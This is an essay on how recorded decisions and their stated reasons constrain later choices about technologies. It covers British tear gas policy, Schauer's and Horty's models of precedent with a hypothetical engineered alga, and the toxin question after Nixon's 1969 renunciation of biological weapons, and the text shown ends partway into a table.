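# Precedent-setting in the governance of transformative technologies: how a recorded decision constrains future choices

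## What a recorded decision is, and how it can bind without a court

A precedent is a past decision that people treat as a reason to decide a later, similar case the same way. Courts rely on precedents daily, but governments, groups of states and companies also set them when they halt or restrict a technology, such as a weapon or a laboratory technique, and record their reasons. No court enforces most of these decisions, but officials who had no part in one, and who gain nothing from the deal that produced it, often argue as though they were bound by it.

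British policy on tear gas is a small example of this pattern. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of poisonous gases in war. In February 1930 a Foreign Office minister, Hugh Dalton, told Parliament that the Protocol covered tear gases but not smoke screens, because smoke screens were not poisonous. By 1970 the government had decided that the Protocol did not cover CS, a newer irritant. According to Hansard, the official report of Parliament, for 2 February 1970, the Foreign Secretary, Michael Stewart, quoted Dalton's answer and said it was still the government's position, though he could have called it out of date after forty years. He said CS was different because it was "not significantly harmful to man" except in very unusual circumstances, and was less toxic than the smokes Dalton had allowed. In Hansard for 13 February 1970 a junior minister, Evan Luard, confirmed that Britain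 still regarded another tear gas, CN, as banned in war.

No court was about to hear the matter, and Dalton's answer was decades old, so why did Stewart go to the trouble? The word "precedent" covers several different pressures that might have influenced him, and they need to be separated.

### Decision, rationale and bargain

The decision is what somebody stopped or allowed. The recorded rationale is the reason given for it in a public or official document, whether or not that was the real motive. The original bargain is the exchange of interests and concessions that made the decision possible.

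*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts an episode from early genetic engineering that includes a decision, a rationale and a bargain. In February 1977 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted an ordinance on recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The council decided to let the work go ahead inside the city under local rules. Mayor Alfred Vellucci had put the rationale on record the previous June, saying that the public should take a major role in the debate because everyone stood to be affected. The bargain was between Harvard and MIT, which faced a complete ban if a citizens' review board could not agree on acceptable rules, and residents, who wanted a biohazards committee and regular inspections beyond what federal rules required. The threat of a ban is long gone, but people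 can still cite Vellucci's reason when a new laboratory technique appears.

A decision's rationale can also apply to many more cases than the decision itself. In 1922 an American judge refused to admit a lie-detector result at the murder trial of James Frye, and a federal court then held that scientific evidence must come from methods with "general acceptability" among scientists. The court was ruling on one defendant's lie-detector result, but its rationale became a test for all kinds of scientific evidence. The scope of that rationale, meaning the range of later cases that a decision or its stated reason covers, was still limited to the courts. Issues in Science and Technology cites a 1983 government estimate of more than a million polygraph tests a year for hiring alone, outside the federal government.

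Lawyers mostly consider a ruling's stated rationale and ignore any bargain behind it. In *Impeaching Precedent*, Barzun asks whether a court should give a ruling less weight on evidence that political pressure produced it, and finds that courts and scholars have hardly raised the question. Politics has no such convention. In *Political Stare Decisis*, Tamir (2021) argues that later officials will want to know what the people involved really believed, and what would happen to anyone who now acted otherwise. So outside court, a rationale that everybody knows to be cover for a deal presumably starts with less weight than a sincere one.

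### Following a precedent and learning from experience

In common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, courts stand by earlier rulings on the same question, a practice called stare decisis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, lower courts must follow higher ones, and most appeal courts follow their own past rulings unless they have strong grounds to overrule them. Only the ruling on the disputed point of law binds, not side remarks in the judgment. A later court may still decline to follow a ruling by pointing to a relevant difference in the new case, which lawyers call distinguishing. The philosopher John Horty has worked out formally how much room this leaves. Even in law, there are live disputes over which part of a decision carries authority and whether precedent binds anyone outside the judiciary, as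 Capps (2026) notes in *The Holistic Theory of Precedent*.

Following a precedent means doing the same thing again because it was decided that way before, even when the person now deciding thinks the earlier decision was wrong. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer distinguished this from learning from experience in a 1987 article, *Precedent*, and illustrated the difference in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). If he boils an egg for six minutes and likes the result, he boils the next one for six minutes because the first taught him that six minutes is the right time. His earlier choice doesn't bind him.

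Much of what passes for precedent in technology policy is really learning from experience, as when a government restricts a new pathogen technique because the last one caused an accident. The government would be following precedent if it applied an old restriction to the new technique because that is how it decided before, even though its own advisers now think the restriction pointless. Precedent also differs from analogy. Schauer (2007) points out in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* that people pick an analogy from many candidates because it helps them decide well, whereas a binding precedent constrains them whether they find it helpful or not.

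Schauer concedes that it sounds perverse to repeat a decision one thinks mistaken. The defence is that people plan around settled answers, and that nobody can keep every question open at once. But he doubts that the practice of following precedent extends far beyond courts. Nobody thinks presidents should follow predecessors they disagree with, and voters often elect them specifically to change course.

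That objection to precedent without courts is serious and partly right, but institutions differ from individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that they often treat what they did before as a constraint, whatever they now think of it. Gerhardt (2008), in *Non-Judicial Precedent*, holds that in American constitutional law precedents set outside the courts are more pervasive than judicial ones, even on matters as serious as presidential succession and war powers. Tamir's examples from three countries include Franklin Roosevelt's failure in 1937 to enlarge the US Supreme Court, which many still cite as a precedent against changing the number of justices, and Canada's 1992 referendum on the Charlottetown Accord, a package of constitutional changes. The law did not require that referendum, in which voters rejected the package, but many Canadians now believe that any major amendment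 needs one.

### Routes by which a decision binds

A recorded decision can bind officials through **demands for consistency**. When someone quotes it, an official must follow it, distinguish it or admit to a change of mind. Stewart's colleagues faced such demands for months. Lord Brockway invoked forty years of policy under Labour, National and Conservative governments (Hansard, 26 February 1970), and an MP read out a United Nations resolution of 1966 and a British minister's 1969 speech at Geneva (Hansard, 19 March 1970). The Prime Minister, Harold Wilson, had answered with another distinction, that CS had not been developed when ministers took the 1930 decisions (Hansard, 10 March 1970).

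This route depends on written records. Tamir argues that political precedents usually form slowly, because a single vote or standoff is ambiguous and often leaves no authoritative text. A written reason removes some of that difficulty, since a critic can find it decades later. Nine months before Stewart gave his written answer, *The Position of Various Nations During the Interwar Period (1969)*, a compilation on tear gas and the Protocol, had cited a British memorandum of November 1930 on the same point.

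**Reputation and norms.** Breaking with a past decision can make a government look unreliable. According to Hansard for 4 May 1970, Philip Noel-Baker, who had taken part in the 1930 discussions, told Stewart that foreigners would now think Britain had contempt for its treaty obligations. Stewart did not think foreigners took that view.

Reputation constrains actors most where there is a norm, a shared expectation about what a certain kind of actor ought to do. In 1976, for example, Wilson announced that he would resign only once his party had elected a new leader, and later prime ministers have faced an expectation to do the same. In Tamir's account, a past event can bind because it signals that such a norm exists. It can also bind because an institution has a general norm of respecting its past decisions. Officials comply to avoid embarrassment or losing their jobs, or because they want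 others to keep to arrangements that they value themselves. A taboo is a norm so strong that people hardly consider breaking it, whatever the advantage, and the usual example is the taboo against using nuclear weapons in war.

A focal point is an option that people settle on because each expects the others to, often because it is simple or has been used before. Two armies may halt at a river without negotiating, since each expects the other to stop there. People also agree more easily on a limit of "none at all" than on "a little". A past decision can serve as a focal point even for people who have forgotten or never accepted the reason for it. These expectations can also fade. The United States waited for Security Council approval before the Gulf War of 1991, and observers took that as a precedent for acting through the Council. But Tamir notes that the country often acted alone soon afterwards.

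Customary international law is unwritten law formed by what states generally do in the belief that they are legally bound. States honoured the immunity of foreign envoys for centuries before a 1961 convention codified the rules. A state's stated reason for acting matters because it can be evidence of that belief. A state that gives up a weapon and says the law forbids it gives such evidence, but giving up the weapon because it is useless adds little to custom.

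A recorded decision can bind people through budgets and institutions. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health based its rules for recombinant DNA research on recommendations biologists had made the year before at a conference in Asilomar, California. Researchers with federal grants then had to follow the rules, whether or not they agreed with them. The US Atomic Energy Act went further by making whole categories of nuclear information "born secret", or classified until someone reviewed and released it, so an official can keep a document closed without having to argue for doing so.

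This last route is path dependence, the tendency of an early choice to make later departures from it hard, with or without any stated reason. Railway gauge is the standard example. Once the track is down, changing its width is extremely expensive, whether or not anyone remembers why the first engineers chose it. But path dependence constrains only what physically or administratively depends on the first choice, so a railway's gauge has no bearing on how to build an airport. Precedent proper can extend to a technology that did not exist when the decision was made, because it works through similarity, and someone has to say what makes the new case similar.

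Schauer argues in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* that decision-makers ascribe such likeness to cases. Any two cases share some features and differ in others, so following a precedent means disregarding differences, sometimes real ones. Tear gas resembled poison gas as a chemical that soldiers might release on a battlefield, but it also resembled a truncheon as a police tool. *A Historical Sociology of Teargas in Britain and the Empire, 1925-1965* describes how it gained acceptance in policing while treaties prohibited it in war, and how some states later used its police role to justify military use. A recorded rationale influences which comparison people choose, and it can lead them to permit something. Dalton had explicitly said that tear gases were prohibited, but he had also said that smoke was exempt because it was not poisonous, and Stewart used that reason to exempt a tear gas from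 the prohibition.

### What would show that the record had an effect

Observers often can't tell whether people are following a precedent or their own interests. Tamir gives the example of Germany's chancellor, who comes from the largest party in the coalition. Some call this a binding precedent, while others attribute it to what the parties want when they negotiate. Citing a precedent is also weak evidence that it binds. In 2016 Mitch McConnell, then leader of the US Senate majority, refused a hearing to Barack Obama's Supreme Court nominee, citing a supposed precedent against appointments in a president's final year, but in 2020 he helped confirm Donald Trump's nominee in the final year of Trump's term.

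Schauer has proposed a stricter test for judges, which counts only the cases in which a judge would have decided differently but for precedent. A precedent does not constrain anyone who may drop it merely for thinking it wrong. Edmundson (2007), in *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court*, accepts most of this but thinks it can lead people to undercount precedent's influence. A judge may have reasons of both policy and precedent for the same result, so that precedent contributes to the decision without being decisive. Or she may have no view of her own and follow the precedent instead of forming one. This second possibility matters for new technologies because officials often have no settled view of them.

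It is harder to show that the written reason, and not just the decision, constrained later choices. Good evidence would be an official who gives up something useful that the wording of the old reason rules out, or accepts a narrower version that the wording allows. Private papers in which officials name the old statement as the obstacle would be better evidence than speeches. The case would also be stronger if the restraint outlived the offices and budgets built around it, since path dependence could then explain less, or if similar restrictions without a published reason had faded sooner.

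By that standard the CS affair is suggestive at best, because the record did not stop the government from doing what it wanted with CS. The Spectator's *The voice of the turtle* (1970) relayed press accounts that the senior official in the Foreign Office's disarmament department had objected very strongly, but he may have disliked the policy for reasons unrelated to 1930. Luard's concession on CN is better evidence, because there the government kept to its earlier position. But if Britain had no wish to use CN in war, it gave up nothing it wanted by conceding the point.

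## How a stated reason limits the next decision

Michael Stewart exempted CS with a reason that Hugh Dalton had given for exempting smoke. In a 1995 article, *Giving Reasons*, Schauer explained why a reason given for one decision carries over to others, and he restated the argument in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*. His premises are that a reason is more general than the decision it supports, and that giving a reason commits the speaker, at least on the face of it, to the other cases the reason covers. If both are true, anyone who explains a decision also takes a position on cases they cannot yet foresee.

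### Schauer's two premises

A stated reason usually covers more than the decision it explains. A man who says he has an umbrella because the forecast is for rain implies that he carries one whenever the forecast is for rain. Courts also give general reasons. In a case from *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, a boy had suffocated under a sand pile, and the California Supreme Court rejected the claim by explaining why sand piles in general are not "attractive nuisances", the legal term for hazards that lure children. The reason behind a reason applies even more widely. In 1965 the US Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law against contraceptives because it restricted privacy, and lawyers could then argue from privacy in cases that had nothing to do with contraception.

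Schauer says only that reasons are "almost always" more general than the decisions they support. A government could say that it was halting a project because of everything about that project. Such a reason would apply to hardly any other case, but it would also explain very little. A bigger difficulty is that reasons vary in how general they are. When the American judge Benjamin Cardozo held Buick liable in 1916 to the final buyer of a defective car, he could have given a reason about Buicks, cars or manufactured goods. The facts supported all three equally well, and he chose the broadest. Schauer's premise still holds, but how much a reason commits the speaker to depends on how broadly they word it.

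Schauer defends the premise about commitment by comparing giving a reason to making a promise. Both lead other people to rely on what they hear, he argues, and it is wrong to invite that reliance and then undercut it. If he tells a friend that he gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa, the friend may well ask him to donate to another charity that does the same. He can still refuse, perhaps because the charities differ in other ways or because he has run out of money, but he now has to explain why.

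The comparison with promising is imperfect because a minister explaining a halt may not intend to be bound, as people who promise usually do, and because it is less clear who has relied on the explanation. Still, some people probably do rely on it. A laboratory that abandons a technique the minister never mentioned, because it shares the feature the minister objected to, has relied on the reason and not just on the decision, whether or not the minister was sincere. Schauer accepts that judges often choose an outcome first and look for legal support afterwards, so a commitment that required them to be sincere would not bind many of them.

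Giving a reason doesn't guarantee that the speaker will follow it. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce private agreements against selling homes to Black buyers. Its reason was that private discrimination becomes the state's own act once a court enforces it. That reasoning would also have covered racist wills and the use of trespass laws to remove Black protesters, but the Court never applied it so widely and avoided mentioning *Shelley* in the later cases. But when the Court said in 1992 that Congress may not compel the states to run a federal regulatory programme, it seemed to mean what it said, and Schauer had seen no sign by 2009 that it was retreating from that position. The premise that a reason commits the speaker is therefore best read as a claim that anyone who departs from the reason has to explain why. A lawyer who can quote a court's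 words starts with an advantage, even if the words were not strictly necessary to the ruling.

Because a stated reason limits later decisions, decision-makers have a motive to say little. In its 2006 term, the US Supreme Court received 8,922 requests for review and decided 73 cases with full opinions. It typically gives no reason when it turns a request down. Schauer thinks a court that explains itself narrowly may just want to keep its options open, rather than being sloppy or lazy. A ministry that halts a technology without explanation may also want to keep its options open.

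On his account, giving a reason creates only a presumption, but he doesn't say what is enough to overturn it. The donor who has run out of money has a good excuse, but if any excuse were enough, the commitment wouldn't bind anyone.

### Horty's reason model

The legal philosopher Grant Lamond proposed an account of how a stated reason limits later decisions in 2005, and John Horty turned it into a formal theory called the reason model. The fullest version is in his book *The Logic of Precedent* (Horty, 2025). Under this theory, a decision records how somebody weighed the considerations on each side, and later decision-makers may reach any result that doesn't contradict that weighing.

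*Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) defines a factor as a feature of a case that counts for or against an outcome, and a reason as a set of factors that all favour the same outcome. A case is written c = ⟨X, R, s⟩, where X is the set of all factors present, R is the reason the decision-maker gave, and s is the outcome. R may contain only factors from X that favour s.

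Each case creates a ranking of reasons. Let A be the set of factors in X that favoured the losing side, and let R be the stated reason. The decision ranks U below V whenever U is part of A and V contains all of R. The stated reason therefore outweighs all the factors that favoured the losing side, and so does any larger reason that includes it.

A collection of cases is inconsistent if it ranks U below V and also V below U. A new decision is permissible if adding it to the collection creates no inconsistency. An outcome is required if deciding the other way would create an inconsistency, whichever reason available in the new case were given for it.

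### A halt with one reason or two

Suppose a company has engineered an alga that removes carbon dioxide from seawater, and the government must decide whether to allow its release. The alga is cheap and would bring jobs to coastal towns, but it spreads by itself and harms fish. The government blocks the release.

If the government's only stated reason for halting the alga is that it spreads by itself, it has ranked spreading above cheapness, jobs, and the two combined. A year later, another company offers an engineered bacterium that spreads and is cheap but does not harm fish. The government must halt it too, because allowing it for being cheap would mean ranking cheapness above spreading, reversing the earlier decision.

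Now suppose the government had said it halted the alga because the alga spreads and harms fish. It would then have judged only that spread and harm to fish together outweigh the benefits. Nobody would know how it weighs spread alone, so it could allow the bacterium without contradicting that decision.

The four factors, two for a halt and two against, allow nine combinations with at least one factor on each side. The single reason settles the six in which the organism spreads, while the joint reason settles only the three in which it both spreads and harms fish. Citing an extra factor makes a halt look better supported, but a later organism then needs more features to fall under it. Officials who want a halt to cover future technologies should therefore base it on one factor, if they really think that factor is sufficient.

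The remaining combinations are open, and so is any case involving factors that nobody has yet weighed against each other. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) marks such cases with a question mark in place of an outcome. Its example uses two precedents from trade secrets law, in which a firm sues a rival for taking confidential information. One was decided on the basis of deception, and the other on the basis of the owner's disclosure of the secret to outsiders. Neither settles a dispute in which the rival bribed an employee but could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart. When there are only one or two earlier decisions about a new technology, most questions will presumably be open in the same way.

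All of this assumes that somebody has already established which factors are present. In a real dispute, the company may deny that its alga spreads "by itself" if it needs warm water, or may say that the harm to fish is too slight to count. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) illustrates how hard it is to settle such questions, even in an established field. CATO, a computer system for arguing about American trade secrets cases, uses 26 factors, 13 for each side, with written conditions for when each applies. One factor favours the owner if the owner took security measures, and another favours the rival if the owner took none. If the measures were feeble, perhaps neither applies. Bench-Capon also lists security measures under two headings, because otherwise the scheme would not fit how a court had ruled, and warns readers not to rely on the analysis in court.

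A partial reply is that Horty applies the same account to words with open boundaries, so earlier rulings on whether something "spreads by itself" can serve as precedents for the next such ruling. People can still disagree, but about a narrower question. Careful drafting also helps, because "multiplies in open water without human help" leaves much less to argue about than "dangerous".

### What a new factor allows

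Next, a third company offers a cheap organism that spreads but has a kill switch, which lets its operators destroy it with a harmless chemical. The government can allow this organism even if spreading was its only reason for halting the alga. It can't justify this by the low cost, which it has already ranked below spread, but it can cite the kill switch, which the alga lacked and the earlier decision did not weigh. Allowing the organism for this reason is called distinguishing the earlier decision, and it leaves the old ranking unchanged.

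The new decision adds the ranking {kill switch} above {spreads}. If a fourth organism spreads and has a kill switch, and no other factor favours a halt, the government must allow it. If the organism also harms fish, the government may allow or halt it, but it can no longer give spread alone as its reason for a halt. If the government had cited the kill switch and the low price together, it would still be free to halt an expensive organism with a kill switch.

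The model rules out some attempts to distinguish a precedent, because the difference an official cites has to be a factor that favours the other outcome. Harold Wilson's point that CS had not been developed in 1930 is only a difference of date, which on its own is no argument for using the gas. Stewart's claim that CS was not significantly harmful is a factor of the right kind. Officials may still be able to distinguish any precedent if they can cite enough factors, since every new technology may have something new in its favour.

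A flimsy distinction also constrains officials' later decisions. A government that allows a spreading organism because it would bring scientific prestige has ranked prestige above uncontrolled spread, and the next applicant will cite that ranking. But the constraint may be weak, since the government can cite several minor benefits jointly to create an exception that hardly anyone else can use. The model does not require the new factor to be weighty.

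If the absence of harm counts as a factor in favour, the government could allow the bacterium simply because it does not harm fish, and the single-reason halt constrains much less than it appears to from the count above. Mullins thinks counting an absence this way is sometimes legitimate but resists it as a general method. In a trade secrets case, for example, bribing an employee counts against the rival, but not having bribed anyone does not count in the rival's favour. Officials also may not know whether a feature is absent. CATO likewise gives weight to an absence only where it has a separate factor for it, and the lack of security measures is the only example. Before using the model, the government would have to decide whether harmlessness to fish is a benefit or just one problem fewer, because the outcome depends on that choice.

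A more promising reply is to group factors by the question they bear on. Bench-Capon illustrates this with *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, a 1987 Alabama dispute over the recipe for Lynchburg Lemonade, a drink. The distillery argued that others could easily copy the recipe, but the court held that this did not by itself prevent it from being a trade secret. Mason's complaint concerned a breach of confidence. An opponent in a later dispute about bribery could use that difference to distinguish the case, but it has no bearing on whether easily copied information can be a trade secret. If the parties treat secrecy and wrongdoing as separate questions, they can still use *Mason* as a precedent on secrecy.

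If a government had said that it halted the alga because nobody could control it, it could treat a later case differently only because of a difference related to control, such as a kill switch, and not because of prestige. Trade secrets law has an agreed list of the questions that matter, but a government halting a new technology usually has no such list unless it writes one into its reasons.

Grouping similar reasons can also widen a narrow one. In the arguments that Bench-Capon describes, when an opponent points out a difference between two cases, a lawyer may reply that bribery in the new case plays the same part as deception in the old one. If the government had halted the alga because it spreads and harms fish, critics could say that an organism that spreads and harms seabirds deserves the same treatment. The reason model would not require a halt, but a government would probably find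 the comparison hard to dismiss.

### If only the outcome counts, or the rule does

Horty contrasts his account with a simpler one, the result model, which leaves out the stated reason. Under that model, a precedent governs a new case only if the case has every factor that favoured the winning side before and no additional factor against that side. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*, because the new case is at least as strong for the same outcome. If the government halted the alga, it must also halt an organism that spreads, harms fish and is no cheaper or better for jobs. It need not halt the bacterium, which lacks one of the alga's faults.

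In the alga example, the result model settles the same three combinations as the joint reason does. So a government that cites every factor in favour of a halt binds its successors no more tightly than if everyone ignored its reasons. The models differ on *Mason*, where the recipe was both unique and carefully guarded, but the court did not mention uniqueness in the passage that Bench-Capon quotes. On the reason model, security measures alone therefore outweigh ease of copying, whereas on the result model an opponent can argue that Mason might have lost with a less unusual recipe.

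The two models can also merge in practice. A later government that regrets having said "it spreads" might claim that it really meant "it spreads and harms fish", since the alga did both. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation and shows that courts do it. English law once held that employers were not liable when one employee injured another. The House of Lords, then the highest court, avoided that doctrine by reading the earlier cases as applying only to employees engaged in the same activity. A reinterpretation of this kind cannot change a case's outcome or add a factor that was never present. But without another limit, decision-makers can keep adding factors until the reason includes everything that favoured the outcome, and Mullins proves that the reason model then becomes equivalent to the result model.

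Mullins argues that reinterpretation should count as a restricted kind of overruling, which needs more justification than distinguishing does. According to Mullins, Horty also regards it as overruling by implication. Lamond thinks the label makes no difference for most purposes. It probably makes some difference for governments, because critics can compare the supposed meaning with the words of a published text. Adding a factor to the old reason is much easier when people's memories are the only evidence of it.

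Larry Alexander, an American legal philosopher, holds that the stated rule itself binds. If the government stated a rule that it halts organisms that spread by themselves, it must also halt the one with the kill switch, unless it has the authority to overrule its earlier decision and does so openly. The table compares the three accounts, assuming that the government halted the alga only because it spreads and treats harmlessness to fish as neutral.

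| Features of the later organism | Result model | Reason model | Alexander's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads, harms fish, is cheap | Halt | Halt | Halt |
| Spreads, is cheap | Open | Halt | Halt |
| Harms fish, is cheap | Open | Open | Open |
| Spreads, is cheap, has a kill switch | Open | Open | Halt |

Supporters of the strict view argue that a rule hardly constrains people who can add an exception whenever they want one. Joseph Raz, building on work by A. W. B. Simpson, gave the standard reply that later courts may only narrow a rule, and that the narrowed rule must still produce the original result in the case that created it. "Halt whatever spreads, unless it has a kill switch" passes both tests. "Halt whatever spreads, unless it is cheap" fails the second, because the alga was cheap and the new rule would have allowed it. "Halt whatever harms fish" fails the first, because it covers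 organisms that the old rule did not.

In an earlier paper, *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty proved that this way of amending rules is equivalent to the reason model. The two conditions permit exactly the changes that leave the existing rankings consistent, so they aren't arbitrary, though a court that thinks it can improve a rule might wonder why it may only narrow it. The result also shows that distinguishing is not a licence to do anything, though Alexander can still object that it offers less certainty than a strict rule. His view suits governments less well than courts. A strict rule binds a lower court because it can't overrule a higher one, but a government can usually overrule itself, and may do so sooner if the only alternative is to apply an old rule to a case that nobody had in mind.

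### Consistency without a court

Horty's theory describes what consistency requires, but nobody outside a court has a legal duty to be consistent in this way. Bench-Capon notes that even judges may not respect the formal constraint. Outside the courts, it is also hard to decide whose decisions belong in the collection. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025) point out in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* that real bodies of case law contain conflicting precedents, whereas Horty's model assumes there are none. Courts can resolve these conflicts because they have a hierarchy. In England and Wales, the decisions of the county courts bind no other court, those of the Court of Appeal bind the courts below it, and where precedents conflict, the more recent decision of the higher court prevails. States have no such hierarchy, so if one country halts the alga and another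 releases it, neither has contradicted itself, and no rule of seniority determines which decision a third country should follow.

The model therefore fits best when the same body that gave reasons for an earlier decision must make a related one. Richard Nixon's government was in this position when it had to decide about toxins after renouncing biological weapons. An AI company is in the same position when it has explained why it withheld one AI model and must decide about the next. The model can also fit a group of states that signed the same statement of reasons. In these settings, Schauer's argument applies even without a court, because critics can demand consistency themselves.

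Horty's account separates answers that are consistent with the earlier decision from answers that reverse it. If the government allows an organism with a kill switch, it can truthfully say that its earlier judgement stands. If it treats harmlessness to fish as neutral and allows the bacterium merely because it is cheap, it cannot say that, and critics can show from the record that it has reversed itself. It is free to do so, and may have good grounds, such as new evidence that spreading organisms die out quickly. But it would have to defend the reversal, which is harder than claiming that the old decision never covered the case.

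## Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons and the toxin question

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and publicly explained why. His statement did not mention toxins, the poisons that living organisms make, and within weeks his officials disagreed about whether the renunciation covered them. Their disagreement tests whether a recorded reason can decide a question that the people who gave it had not considered. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes and secret memoranda in which the officials discussed what they thought the November decision committed them to.

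### Public reasons and private motives

Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics and harm the health of future generations. The United States would therefore give up every method of biological warfare, including agents that only incapacitate people, and limit its research to defence. He also backed the principles of a British draft treaty against biological warfare. However, the country would keep its chemical weapons to deter or retaliate for a chemical attack, though it would not use them first.

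National Security Decision Memorandum 35, a secret order of the same date, turned the policy into instructions and was slightly more permissive. Nixon had spoken publicly of defensive research such as immunisation, but the memorandum also allowed research into the offensive side of biological agents where officials needed it to work out a defence.

At the National Security Council meeting a week earlier, epidemics had barely come up. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, mentioned them as one of several unknowns, but his main objection was that germs were poor weapons for retaliation because they might take two weeks to incubate. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, thought they had no deterrent value. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to keep the stockpile because it was cheap and nobody could verify what an enemy had. But he admitted that the chiefs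 felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones.

Laird was more worried about nerve gas than germ weapons. He said that people who opposed germ weapons also opposed gas, and that the country was on the verge of losing its chemical capability. He wanted to separate the two subjects. Nixon agreed, and the first item in Memorandum 35 abolished the term "Chemical and Biological Warfare". Nixon also told the meeting that public relations mattered. According to Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, Laird had asked for the policy review in April because he expected criticism of the programmes to grow. In the original bargain, the Pentagon gave up biological weapons, which few of its leaders valued, hoping to protect the chemical weapons they did value.

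The weapons may not have been as useless as this suggests. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, the programme had finally reached fruition after 25 years when Nixon ended it. But Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government on these weapons, recalls in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that the programme's scientists had great trouble getting any of the armed services to want a biological weapon. Either way, the danger of epidemics seems to have been a small part of Nixon's reasons for acting, though it made up most of the explanation he gave.

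### A weapon in neither category

Like nerve gas, toxins do not reproduce, so the illnesses they cause cannot spread from person to person. But in 1970 the armed forces had to extract the toxins that interested them from organisms, and the symptoms often looked like those of an infection. Botulinum toxin, for example, comes from a bacterium and takes hours to kill.

Experts classified toxins as either chemical or biological agents. Meselson (1970) noted in *What Policy for Toxins?* that a United Nations report called them chemicals, whereas American military writings had until recently called them biological agents. The British draft treaty did not explicitly ban toxins, but it banned growing bacteria to make toxin weapons.

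By late December officials had decided to classify toxins as chemicals, with DuBridge's approval, which would let the armed forces carry on much as before. When the National Security Council's Review Group met in January, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, described a programme that still included offensive research and left production open. The stocks were tiny, at less than 15 pounds of lethal toxins and 100 pounds of incapacitating ones, but any serious production would have used the same methods and plants as germ weapons. Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, describe a laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and a factory at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, that made biological agents and loaded them into bombs and spray tanks. Vincent McRae, of the White House science office, warned the Review Group that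 making toxins this way meant "getting into biological production by the back door".

The disagreement soon leaked. The State Department's list of declassified documents, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, includes a Pentagon paper from late 1969 about a New York Times story on whether Nixon's statement covered toxins. On 31 December Kissinger, in *National Security Study Memorandum 85*, ordered a review of toxin policy "in light of" the November decisions. His aide Michael Guhin had advised him that the real issue was how useful toxins were as chemical weapons. If officials had followed that advice strictly, Nixon's reasons for renouncing biological weapons would have been irrelevant to the toxin question.

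### Three options and one decision

Kissinger began the Review Group's meeting on 29 January 1970 by asking what a toxin was, and later asked whether keeping the whole toxin programme would in effect nullify the President's decision on biological weapons. Frank Shakespeare, head of the US Information Agency, thought keeping it would weaken the entire effect of Nixon's statement. A State Department official said that toxins might be chemical, but were "biological in the public mind".

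The group sent Nixon three options. The Joint Chiefs wanted to stay free to develop and stockpile toxins, however they were made. DuBridge, Kissinger and the Deputy Secretary of Defense, David Packard, preferred to give up toxins made by biological processes but keep the option of synthetic ones. Shakespeare, the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to give up both kinds.

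The advisers who disagreed about synthetic toxins both argued from the November announcement and wanted to be faithful to it, but they differed about its purpose. DuBridge (1970), in *Memorandum From the President's Science Adviser*, called the middle option the soundest way to carry out the policy Nixon had already stated. He argued that it would answer most critics by closing the biological factories, while a wider ban would only restrict the Pentagon further. Gerard Smith (1970), in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, argued that keeping any toxin option would damage the announcement's credibility and might also stimulate other countries' interest in toxins.

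Kissinger gave Nixon two reasons for keeping synthetic toxins. Research might turn up something useful, and he did not want to rule that out unilaterally. He also feared that renouncing one chemical weapon made by chemical means would set a precedent, leading people to ask "why should we not renounce all chemical weapons". He had told the Review Group that officials would have to check every weapon in the chemical arsenal to make sure it did not also occur in nature.

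Meselson sent Kissinger his paper on 20 January, nine days before the meeting, arguing that policy should not depend on a technical definition. He argued that nerve agents were better weapons for the United States because they act quickly and pass through the skin, which forces enemy soldiers into cumbersome suits, whereas a mask is enough protection against toxins. Toxins might eventually offer a way to cover large areas with very little material, but this would mostly help poorer countries that wanted a cheap means of killing civilians, and an American programme would show them how to do it.

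In another section of his paper, on the President's authority and credibility, Meselson quoted a 9 January editorial in which the Washington Post held that disease should not be a weapon and wrote of Nixon, "He can scarcely have renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism."

Nixon chose the widest ban, which the White House announced on 14 February. National Security Decision Memorandum 44, dated 20 February, renounced stockpiling toxins or using them in retaliation, whether the toxins came from organisms or chemical synthesis. Kissinger had recommended the middle option. His recommendation survives with Nixon's initials on it, and above them an unidentified person wrote "Option III", meaning the total ban.

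Meselson told Statecraft that Kissinger later said only the credibility section of Meselson's paper had mattered to Nixon, and that nobody cared about toxins anyway. This account is second-hand and credits Meselson's own paper, and in the same interview he misremembers the editorial as contrasting botulism with nerve gas. Still, it fits the minutes and memoranda of the time, in which officials worried far more about how keeping toxins would look than about giving them up.

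### The two decisions in the reason model

In November, Nixon said he was renouncing biological weapons because their effects, above all epidemics, are uncontrollable. In the reason model's terms, he ranked this reason above the stockpile's low cost, its possible value for retaliation and uncertainty about Soviet weapons. Toxins cannot start an epidemic, so on a literal reading the November ranking does not apply to them, and Nixon could have chosen any of the three options without contradicting himself.

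The officials and critics, however, understood the reason for the November decision differently. The table gives three versions of that reason and the weapons each would cover.

| Reason for renouncing a weapon | Germ weapons | Toxins from organisms | Synthetic toxins | Nerve gas |
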